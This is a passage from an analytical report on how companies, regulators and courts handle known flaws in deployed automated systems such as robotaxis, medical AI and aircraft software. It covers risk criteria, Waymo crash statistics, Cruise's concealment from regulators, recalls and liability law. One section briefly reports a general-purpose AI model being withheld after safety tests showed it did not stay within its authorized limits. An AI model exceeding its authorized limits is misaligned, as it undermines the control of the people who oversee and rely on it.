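The rule also allows a lot of risk when the system it starts from is dangerous. About 40,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the US die on its roads each year, an average risk of about 1 in 8,500. That is above HSE's limit for risks imposed on the public. The comparison isn't exact, because road users accept part of this risk by choosing to travel, but a self-driving car could clearly be safer than human drivers and still be quite dangerous.

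### One flaw, two answers

In a hypothetical city, a fleet of robotaxis has replaced human-driven taxis. The old taxis killed an average of two people a year, and the robotaxis kill 0.5. Of those 0.5 deaths, 0.02 are caused by the cars' known failure to always recognize wheelchair users at night. The fleet has ten years of service left.

The rule that a new system must be at least as good as the old one allows the company to leave the flaw unfixed, because 0.5 is far below 2.

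To apply ALARP, the company has to put a value on preventing a death. HSE used about £1.34 million in 2003 and £1.65 million in 2008. With a round £2 million, the benefit of removing the flaw is

0.02 deaths a year × 10 years × £2 million = £400,000.

The answer then depends on what the repair costs:

| Cost of the repair | Cost ÷ benefit | Does ALARP require it? |
|---|---|---|
| £600,000 | 1.5 | Yes, even with the lowest factor for the public, which is two |
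| £2 million | 5 | Only if the risk counts as high |
| £6 million | 15 | Probably not |

So the two rules disagree at £600,000. They can also disagree the other way round. If the old taxis had killed only 0.3 people a year and no further improvement were affordable, the robotaxis could satisfy ALARP but would fail the comparison with the old system.

Even the last row is uncertain. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* warns that estimates of rare accidents can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the flaw actually kills 0.06 people a year, the benefit of the repair is £1.2 million, and its £6 million cost is only five times as much. Failure rates of trained models are hard to estimate, so a company should be slow to conclude that a repair is too expensive. HSE also does not let companies use a cost-benefit calculation to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. The example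 counts only deaths, and including injuries, as a real calculation would, would strengthen the case for the repair.

### The standards for medical devices and cars

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, puts more weight on benefit. Suppose a manufacturer learns that its scan-reading program misses a rare type of cancer. It estimates how often this will harm patients and how badly, then compares the result with the limits in its own risk management plan. If the risk is too high, it has to reduce it, with warnings to users as the last resort. If the risk is still above the limit and no further reduction is practicable, the manufacturer can keep the product in service only by showing that its medical benefits outweigh that risk. It also has to judge all the remaining risks together and keep collecting information after the sale.

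This makes sense for medicine, where an imperfect treatment may be far better than none. But the standard does not define how much risk is acceptable, so two manufacturers could treat the same flaw differently. The people who benefit may also differ from those who are harmed. Pulse oximeters would easily pass an overall comparison of benefit and risk because they are so useful, but their errors affect patients with darker skin the most.

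ISO 21448 covers road vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. The flood flaw is of this kind, because the Waymo cars did what their software told them to. The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For Waymo's cars, the sorting might look like this:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
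|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | An ordinary dry street | A strange but harmless billboard |
| Hazardous | A flooded fast road after April 2026 | The same road before anyone had noticed the flaw |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups by repairing known flaws or restricting the car's use, and by searching for unknown flaws through analysis and testing. A successful search lengthens the list of known hazards at first, so a company that searches hard may look worse than one that doesn't. The manufacturer must then show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. It chooses the criterion, which may be ALARP or a comparison with human drivers, so the disagreement over the wheelchair flaw arises here too.

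### How a safety case records a known flaw

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped develop the method, require each claim in the argument to follow from more specific claims or from evidence. Any reviewer can attach a doubt, which they call a *defeater*, to any part of the argument. Before the case is finished, someone must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual risk.

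For the invented robotaxis, the company might claim that its cars detect pedestrians in time to stop. If a reviewer objects that the cars sometimes miss wheelchair users at night, and the engineers cannot refute this, the company has to drop that claim. It could instead claim that the cars detect pedestrians in time except in this situation, and record the exception as a residual risk. A useful record would give the estimated harm, the evidence for the estimate, any restriction on use, the person who accepted the risk, and a date for reconsidering it. Without that date, the record could become like the waivers NASA kept granting for the O-rings.

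Bloomfield and Rushby criticize how developers argue that AI is safe. They object to weak tests and point out that there is no good theory for inferring how a system will behave in use from a test result. They find that people who write safety cases for AI are often not skeptical enough, and they name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. A company that wants to release its product will look for evidence that it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore see a use for counter-cases, in which somebody argues that the system is unsafe.

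They also distinguish how safe a system is judged to be from how confident anyone can be in that judgment. An engineer who is 95% confident in each claim should expect to be wrong about one claim in twenty. That error rate may be acceptable for a household appliance but not for an aircraft.

Waymo prepares a safety case to show that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and checks each new software version against its own approval criteria before release. Its public description of this process doesn't explain how the safety case treated the flood or school bus flaws. The search for hazards may have missed them, or Waymo may have accepted them as residual risks, in which case the estimates behind that decision would be useful to see.

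The criticism of laboratory tests applies less to a system with a long record on the road. For common outcomes such as injuries, Waymo now has direct evidence of how its cars perform in service.

### The case for keeping an imperfect system

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known argument for tolerating imperfect cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They simulated many possible futures, comparing the release of self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them. Applied to a system with a known flaw, the argument goes roughly like this:

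1. If the system is not available, people will use something else, such as a human-driven car.
2. The system kills and injures fewer people per mile than that alternative, even with its flaw.
3. Its miles mostly replace the more dangerous miles and do not simply add to them.
4. Keeping it in service does not delay better versions.
5. Of two options, people should choose the one that leads to fewer deaths and injuries, unless there is a strong moral reason against it.

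Therefore the system should stay in service while its makers work on the flaw.

The third premise very likely holds if the system is much safer than human drivers. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to add more than four new miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before total injuries rose.

The fourth is weaker. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, and self-driving cars that are 10% safer could replace them all now. A version that is 90% safer will be ready in ten years. Releasing the first version now saves ten lives a year, or 100 over the decade. But if a scandal over an early death delays the better version by two years, 80 more people die in each of those years, or 160 in total. The early release then leads to more deaths than it prevents. Such a reaction is plausible. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) observes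 that Uber and Cruise each had a single crash that was enough to reduce public confidence and shut down their self-driving programs.

### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

The second premise is a factual claim, and the newest evidence for it comes from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas:

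| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. Anyone can download the data, and an earlier comparison covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. But Waymo chose the methods and has a lot to gain from the result.

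Waymo corrects for the roughly one in three injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police. This favors Waymo, but it is reasonable because Waymo has to report all of its own crashes. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo also compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old vehicles. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would favor Waymo less, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The age of the vehicles seems to matter little. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

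The comparison has other limits that matter more for known flaws. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones. It also combines many software versions, so a new flaw would barely change the total at first. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical test of deaths alone.

Teoh and colleagues, who work for the insurers' institute IIHS, made an independent check. They read companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The study has not yet been through peer review, rests on only 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, and had to use Waymo's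 own mileage. Other robotaxi companies do not publish theirs, so nobody can calculate their rates. (*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing only the types of crashes, but so cannot show whether driverless cars crash less.)

The results also differ between cities. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and a rate 4% above that of human drivers in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crashes, and Waymo also adjusts for its cars spending more time in the busier parts of the city, where people crash more often.

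Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do. That supports keeping the fleet in service, but it doesn't justify leaving a flaw unrepaired, because repairing it would make the cars safer still.

In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state safety offices, complained that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgment that people are 100 times less tolerant of deaths from autonomous vehicles than of deaths from human drivers. They regard the tolerable level of risk as a social and political question that depends on who takes the risk and who benefits.

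### Who bears the remaining risk?

In the invented city, the wheelchair flaw causes 0.02 deaths a year. Spread over a million residents, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 50 million per person, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. But the risk falls on wheelchair users who regularly cross roads at night. If there are only 100 of them, each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, twice HSE's limit for the public.

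HSE's method takes account of who bears the risk. Its inspectors generally assess the risk to a hypothetical person in a particular situation. HSE also notes that society may object to a low average risk if it falls unfairly on vulnerable people. Its guidance for chemical sites accepts good practice as sufficient only if no group or individual faces a relatively high risk that could reasonably be reduced.

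Robotaxis may make wheelchair users safer too. If human-driven taxis had exposed them to a risk of 1 in 2,000, a robotaxi fleet that exposed them to a total risk of 1 in 4,000, including the risk from the flaw, would be an improvement. Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists suggest that its cars make people outside them safer, but the figures do not separate out smaller groups, such as wheelchair users or children getting off school buses. A company that knows its flaw endangers a particular group should therefore estimate the risk to that group before and after its cars arrive, rather than rely on a citywide average.

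### Bystanders who never agreed

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and may read about its flaws first, but pedestrians don't choose to be exposed to it. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets a limit for risks imposed on the public that is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, which reflects a similar concern.

Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with robotaxis, but they never agreed to share it with tired or drunk drivers either. If robotaxis lower pedestrians' risk, it is hard to see how withdrawing the cars would respect their wishes better. Lack of consent is a stronger objection when the company puts off a repair it can afford, because pedestrians then bear a risk that saves the company money. The greater danger from human drivers does little to justify that delay. So although lack of consent is a weak reason to withdraw a system that is safer than human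 drivers, it is a good reason to demand more than the cheapest acceptable level of safety.

### Accidents that strike a whole fleet

Crash rates per mile measure accidents that happen one at a time, so they are a very poor guide to the risk of a faulty update making thousands of cars fail on the same day. Suppose the invented fleet has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of such a failure, and that it would kill 100 people. This adds 0.1 expected deaths a year, which raises the total from 0.5 to 0.6, and the fleet still looks much safer than the old taxis.

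HSE judges large accidents separately. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years, and the fleet exceeds that limit fivefold. HSE wrote this limit for single industrial sites such as chemical plants, so it may be too strict for a city's entire taxi service. (By any such measure, the FAA's estimate of more than 15 further 737 MAX crashes was extraordinarily high.)

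Releasing updates in stages and being able to stop cars remotely may make a failure on this scale very unlikely, but a company's good record is poor evidence that they do. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. By the rule of three, six years without a mass accident rule out only a rate above about one every two years, and the fleet was small for much of that time. To justify confidence, a company has to show that its staged releases and remote stop would work, including when the cellular network is down.

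### Restricting the system instead of withdrawing it

Kalra and Groves compared releasing the cars with waiting, but a company that knows of a flaw in its cars usually has other options. It can keep them away from the dangerous situation and run them everywhere else, much as the Austin school district wanted Waymo to do during school hours. Even if the cars are better than human drivers overall, it does not follow that they should drive past school buses.

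The reply is that a restriction has a cost in safety too, because people may make the same trips with human drivers. In the invented city, the human-driven taxis would kill two people a year if they made all the trips, and the robotaxis would kill 0.48 without the wheelchair flaw. Handing a share *s* of the trips back to human drivers therefore changes the number of deaths by

1.52 × *s* − 0.02 per year,

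provided that those trips include every case in which the flaw could kill. If the company has to give up 0.5% of its trips, the restriction saves about 0.012 lives a year. If it has to give up 5%, the restriction costs about 0.056 lives. The two effects balance at about 1.3%.

A narrow restriction can therefore save lives even when a broad one would increase deaths. The calculation assumes that average human drivers take over every canceled trip, but some passengers would stay at home or take a bus, so restrictions are safer than it suggests. It also ignores fairness. A city might reasonably accept a small increase in total deaths to avoid having 100 wheelchair users bear most of a risk that everyone else could escape. Still, a company that rejects a restriction on safety grounds should show a calculation like this one, with real numbers and for the narrowest restriction that would work.

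### Holding back a new system

Withholding a new system is easier than withdrawing one that people rely on. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose AI model planned for release in October. In internal safety tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

Such a release would be hard to defend by comparing the model with the people it might replace, because there is no measure like crashes per mile for how often people or models exceed their authority. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging such decisions by how much harm a wrong one could do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could undo that harm. OpenAI can end an unnecessary delay at any time, but nobody can take back secret information that a model has leaked.

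## What can regulators and courts do about a known flaw?

OpenAI held its model back voluntarily. If a company keeps a flawed system in service, a regulator may be able to make the company restrict or repair it, and a court may make the company compensate the people it has injured. For either to happen, someone outside the company must first learn about the flaw.

### Who has to report what

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the reporting rules for cars with driver assistance or self-driving systems. The FDA collects reports on medical devices, and NASA runs a confidential system for aviation on behalf of the FAA. The three differ in almost every respect:

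| | Cars | Medical devices | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Carmakers and robotaxi companies | Manufacturers and hospitals, and doctors or patients if they choose | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, if they choose |
| What triggers a report | A crash with the system on in the last 30 seconds, if it causes a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with someone outside a car | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | Anything the reporter considers unsafe, even if nothing happened |
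| Usual deadline | Five days | 30 days for manufacturers | None, but ten days to qualify for protection from penalties |
| What the public may not see | The software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of the crash | Patients' names and trade secrets | Anything that could identify the reporter |

Companies with self-driving systems must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and file monthly reports on some lesser crashes. But the car rules cover only crashes, so Waymo does not have to report that one of its cars passed a stopped school bus if the car touched no one. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media. The three details that companies may claim as confidential are also the ones outsiders most need to connect a crash with a known flaw.

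In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA turned down requests to add near misses, fleet mileage and independent verification to companies' reports. It argued that verification would delay the reports, and that early reports are useful because the evidence is still fresh. That is a good reason, but NHTSA's concern about extra work for companies is less convincing. It estimates that the reports take some 110 companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, about the work of ten full-time employees. If every company spent another two hours a month reporting its mileage, the total would rise by 2,640 hours, or 14%, and outsiders could compare crash rates. NHTSA objects that it designed the system to give early warning, not to compare companies, and that it can request mileage when it investigates.

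A company can also fail to recognize crashes it must report. After Tesla described gaps in its data and labeling, NHTSA concluded that these gaps "could have led to under-reporting" of crashes in poor visibility. The agency is separately investigating long delays in Tesla's crash reports, according to Jalopnik. Neither investigation has found that Tesla hid crashes deliberately. NHTSA also acknowledges that, in earlier reports, some companies listed driver assistance as self-driving technology and vice versa.

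The FDA's rules cover even malfunctions that hurt no one. Reuters found reports on dozens of AI-enabled devices, including a heart monitor that allegedly missed abnormal heartbeats. But somebody has to suspect the device before reporting it, and a doctor who receives a late sepsis alert will probably blame the infection. Even people who file a report often cannot tell whether the AI or another part failed, as with TruDi.

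NASA's system addresses the fear of punishment. The FAA generally doesn't penalize crew members for an unintentional violation if they report it in time, and NASA removes their names. The system therefore collects reports of many near misses that no company would have to disclose. But because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how common a problem is. They also don't oblige anyone to act. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, a captain used the system to complain that the aircraft's flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient". The complaint became widely known only after the second crash.

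### How Cruise withheld the dragging of a pedestrian

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. The car dragged her about 20 feet as it moved. She survived with severe injuries.

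Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. At meetings with regulators, they played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that a poor internet connection may have kept some regulators from seeing it in the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude toward regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

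California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. The company later paid $112,500 to another California regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA. In a criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

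The fines came to about $2.1 million, too little to deter a company of GM's size. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. California could suspend them within about three weeks because Cruise needed the state's permission to run driverless cars. Tesla does not need such a permit to sell driver assistance, so the state has no equally quick way to stop people from using it.

### How a US vehicle recall works

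US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does not approve driving software before they sell it. A company that decides its cars have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days. If the company doesn't think there is a defect, the process usually goes like this:

1. Drivers complain, a company reports a crash, or a journalist discovers a problem.
2. NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the manufacturer for data.
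3. If the defect may be real and significant, the agency upgrades the case to an engineering analysis and investigates in more depth.
4. It then closes the case or asks the company to recall the vehicles.
5. If the company refuses, NHTSA can hear its objections at a public meeting and order a recall. The company can fight the order in court.
6. Under a recall, the company notifies the owners and repairs the vehicles free of charge.
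7. If NHTSA doubts the repair, it can open a recall query.

In court, the government has to prove that the vehicles have a defect and that the defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a significant number of failures, including those caused by foreseeable misuse, can be enough to prove a defect. The government doesn't have to identify the engineering cause, which helps with trained models because nobody may be able to identify the part of the model that is wrong.

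Few cases get that far, because companies usually agree to a recall, but agreement can take years. NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021, and Tesla issued the recall 28 months later. The investigation into Tesla's cars in low visibility spent 17 months in preliminary evaluation alone. But Waymo recalled its cars over the school bus flaw less than eight weeks after NHTSA opened an investigation. The speed depends heavily on whether the company cooperates, because NHTSA cannot quickly take cars off the road while it investigates.

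### Grounding an aircraft

The FAA does have such a power if it finds that an aircraft has an unsafe condition and that other aircraft of the same design probably have it or will develop it. In an emergency it can ground them immediately, without asking for comments first. The manufacturer or an airline can challenge the order in court, but the aircraft stay grounded in the meantime.

The burden of proof then moves to the manufacturer. Boeing had to show that its redesigned software made the 737 MAX safe, and the FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. A mechanical failure can be much quicker to resolve. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and approved an inspection procedure less than three weeks later, which allowed airlines to begin flying them again.

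The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash, although it could legally have grounded the plane. To issue its directive to pilots in November 2018, the agency had to find an unsafe condition, and the same finding could have supported a grounding. It chose the milder measure because it trusted pilots to cope.

### Medical recalls and updates approved in advance

Manufacturers also start most medical device recalls. If a company corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to report this to the FDA within ten working days. The FDA then classifies the recall by severity. A recall can be a software update, so the device may stay in the hospital.

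The FDA can order a recall of a device if it finds a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it, and then gives the company a hearing. The agency rarely uses this power.

A company can know of a flaw for years before it acts, as a case without AI shows. In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and patients could inhale it. FDA inspectors later found company documents from as early as 2016 that discussed the problem. Even after the recall, patients who depended on a ventilator could not simply switch it off, so the FDA advised them to talk to their doctors before they stopped using it.

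A repair can need the FDA's approval. If retraining a model could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer normally has to apply for a new clearance. For the most common kind of clearance, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time it waits for the manufacturer to answer questions. A 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its original application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

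For example, the maker of a scan-reading program may expect hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow the company to retrain the model on images from each new scanner, as long as the new version finds at least 90% of cancers in 500 fresh test cases and does no worse on images from the old scanners. If the program later misses cancers on a new scanner, the company can release a retrained version as soon as that version passes these tests.

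A plan can save months, but only for repairs that somebody foresaw. It also doesn't oblige the manufacturer to make those repairs or the hospital to install them. The FDA has to judge the plan's tests before it sees any of the retrained models, so a weak test may let through several bad updates.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Five articles of the EU's AI Act contain the main duties concerning known flaws in high-risk systems. The "provider" is usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name.

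| Article | What it requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 9 | The provider must look for known and foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and reduce them until the residual risk is acceptable |
| 20 | A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it |
| 72 | The provider must collect and analyze data on how the system performs in use |
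| 73 | The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, within ten if somebody died, or within two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure |
| 79 | A national authority can investigate a dangerous system and set a deadline for correcting, withdrawing or recalling it |

The provider first judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, and Article 9 sets no numerical limit. Two companies could therefore treat the same flaw differently, as they can under the medical device standard. But the provider must document its reasoning, which an authority can then challenge. Another article lets authorities demand action on a dangerous system even if it meets all the Act's requirements. This could matter for trained models, whose flaws may appear only in use.

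The Act covers many medical devices, as well as AI safety components in infrastructure such as power grids and waterworks. Companies report deaths and injuries from medical devices under the EU's medical device rules instead of Article 73, to avoid duplicate reports. The five articles do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU safety laws. EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws, but until they do, a driver cannot rely on Article 9.

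Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk duties, by 16 months to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and by a year to August 2028 for AI embedded in products. Most systems on the market before these dates will come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterward. This spares companies from rebuilding old products, but it could also discourage thorough repairs. A company might make small corrections to a flawed system for years to avoid a redesign that would bring the whole system under the Act.

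### The verdict in Benavides v. Tesla

Courts can deal with a flaw that no regulator has acted on. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to the SUV, and the crash killed her and injured him (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)).

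The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on such roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It was the first such verdict against Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

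The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was

33% × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the plaintiff. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In November, it again asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The case still appears undecided, more than seven years after the crash.

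Even if Tesla loses on liability, it may pay less. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. The trial judge based the limit on the full $129 million in compensation, which allows up to $387 million in punitive damages. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit is about $128 million, and the total Tesla owes falls from $243 million to about $170 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked for at least that reduction, according to Electrek.

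### Does it matter that the company knew?

Tesla could owe compensation even if it did not know its design was dangerous, but Florida law sets a higher standard for punitive damages. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct means the company knew its conduct was wrong and very likely to injure someone but went ahead anyway. Gross negligence means it consciously disregarded people's safety or was indifferent to it. A company's records of a known flaw can therefore be the most important evidence in the case.

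Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had "acted in reckless disregard of human life" for the sake of profit (Fortune). She found enough evidence that Tesla knew about Autopilot's dangers to let the jury decide (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash*). Tesla also tried to keep other Autopilot accidents out of the trial by arguing that they were not similar enough, but the court disagreed (law firm Hanson Bridgett, 2025).

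A Florida appeals court had reached the opposite result earlier in 2025, when it refused to allow punitive damages over the Delray Beach crash, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer eight weeks before the Key Largo crash. The court reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and met all industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misuse. It therefore found no basis to conclude that Tesla knew, or should have known, that Autopilot was likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

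The two decisions are hard to reconcile. By 2019 Tesla had a specific warning from the Williston crash and the NTSB's request. That warning does not prove that Tesla considered deaths likely, especially if it believed Autopilot prevented more crashes than it caused. The appeals court may now have to decide how much a warning proves about a company's state of mind.

Punitive damages can make a repair worth its cost to the company. In the earlier example, a company saved $25 million by leaving a flaw unrepaired. If it also faced a one in five chance of paying $200 million in punitive damages, its expected cost would rise by $40 million, and the repair would be cheaper. The effect is weaker if managers expect to settle quietly or to have left the company before a verdict. Courts often dismissed similar suits against Tesla, and the company settled others before trial.

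### Liability for missing updates in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company knew of the defect or was careless.

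Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes this defense if the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Suppose a home monitor for heart patients becomes unreliable after people start taking a new drug. If the maker could have sent an update but didn't, it can no longer defend itself by arguing that the monitor was safe when sold. The directive makes the maker liable for damage caused by the lack of an update, though it does not require the maker to provide one. The maker is not responsible if the owner failed to install an update.

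A court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, she may only have to show that this is likely. This should help patients injured by trained models, since few could pay an expert to analyze one.

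The directive doesn't apply to products already in use, which remain under the old rules. It provides only for compensation, not punitive damages, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as death, injury and damaged property. A hospital that loses money because a program breaks down therefore needs another legal basis for its claim. The EU had also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but dropped it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

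### Why these powers often fall short

Regulators depend on the companies they investigate to supply evidence. In its investigation of traffic violations by Tesla's FSD, NHTSA directed its questions to everyone involved with the suspected defect since 2016, including contractors and law firms, but Tesla still searches its own records. The public sees even less. Nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the low-visibility investigation were either completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

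Regulators also need staff who can understand the data. In early 2025 NHTSA laid off 4% of its staff at the direction of the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk effectively led at the time. NHTSA said the layoffs would not affect its investigations of Tesla. The FDA had authorized at least 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2026, twice as many as at the end of 2022. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up after losing key staff. The department that oversees the FDA replied that it was working to expand capacity.

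Many rules also assume that a product stays the same after its sale. Florida courts judge a design by the knowledge available when the manufacturer built it. That is fair for a mechanical car, but a Tesla built in 2019 may have received dozens of updates before a crash, and its maker could have used any of them to add a safeguard. Recalls have a similar problem, because by the time NHTSA has tested one version of the software, most of the cars may be running another.

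Withdrawing a flawed system is difficult once people depend on it. A regulator can stop a robotaxi service without leaving a city immobile, but ordering a grid operator to switch off its load-balancing software may cause the blackout the order was meant to prevent. The regulator is then likely to accept a slow repair. Operators who keep a manual or conventional fallback protect themselves against failures and make the regulator's threat of a shutdown more credible.

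The rules can even make it risky for a company to look for flaws. If an engineer writes a memo about a defect, the company may have to report it, and a plaintiff may later read the memo to a jury. A mechanical example is GM's faulty ignition switches, which could turn off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. Some employees had known of problems with the switches for about a decade before GM began its recall in 2014, and GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. A company presentation had advised staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports. Kierans and colleagues describe similar behavior before the Fukushima nuclear disaster, citing research that found a "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry.

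Regulators can reduce this incentive by protecting people who report problems, as NASA's system does for pilots. The EU's rules instead make ignorance less useful to companies. Article 72 of the AI Act requires companies to collect evidence about their systems. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not by showing that it failed to look. Punitive damages also discourage ignorance, though less strongly, because indifference to safety can also justify them. But in a punitive damages case, a company that studied a flaw honestly and decided to accept it may look worse than one that never studied it.

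### The industry's case against stricter duties

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups in support of Tesla's appeal, gives the most detailed version of the industry's argument. The brief is advocacy, but several of its arguments deserve an answer.

The Chamber calls the verdict an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs argued that the Model S needed a driver-facing camera and a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs these features. Tesla could therefore have reduced its legal risk by leaving Autopilot out. If driver assistance saves lives overall, a rule that discourages companies from offering it could lead to more deaths.

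The safeguards have drawbacks too, such as false alarms from automatic braking. The Chamber also warns that jurors judge old designs with hindsight. A feature that was new in 2019 may seem so ordinary by the time of a trial that leaving it out looks reckless. The Chamber would rather have engineers and safety regulators oversee these design choices.

An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages innovation by rewarding companies for making safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Liability could plausibly both encourage and hurt innovation, and neither side has measured which effect is larger in this industry.

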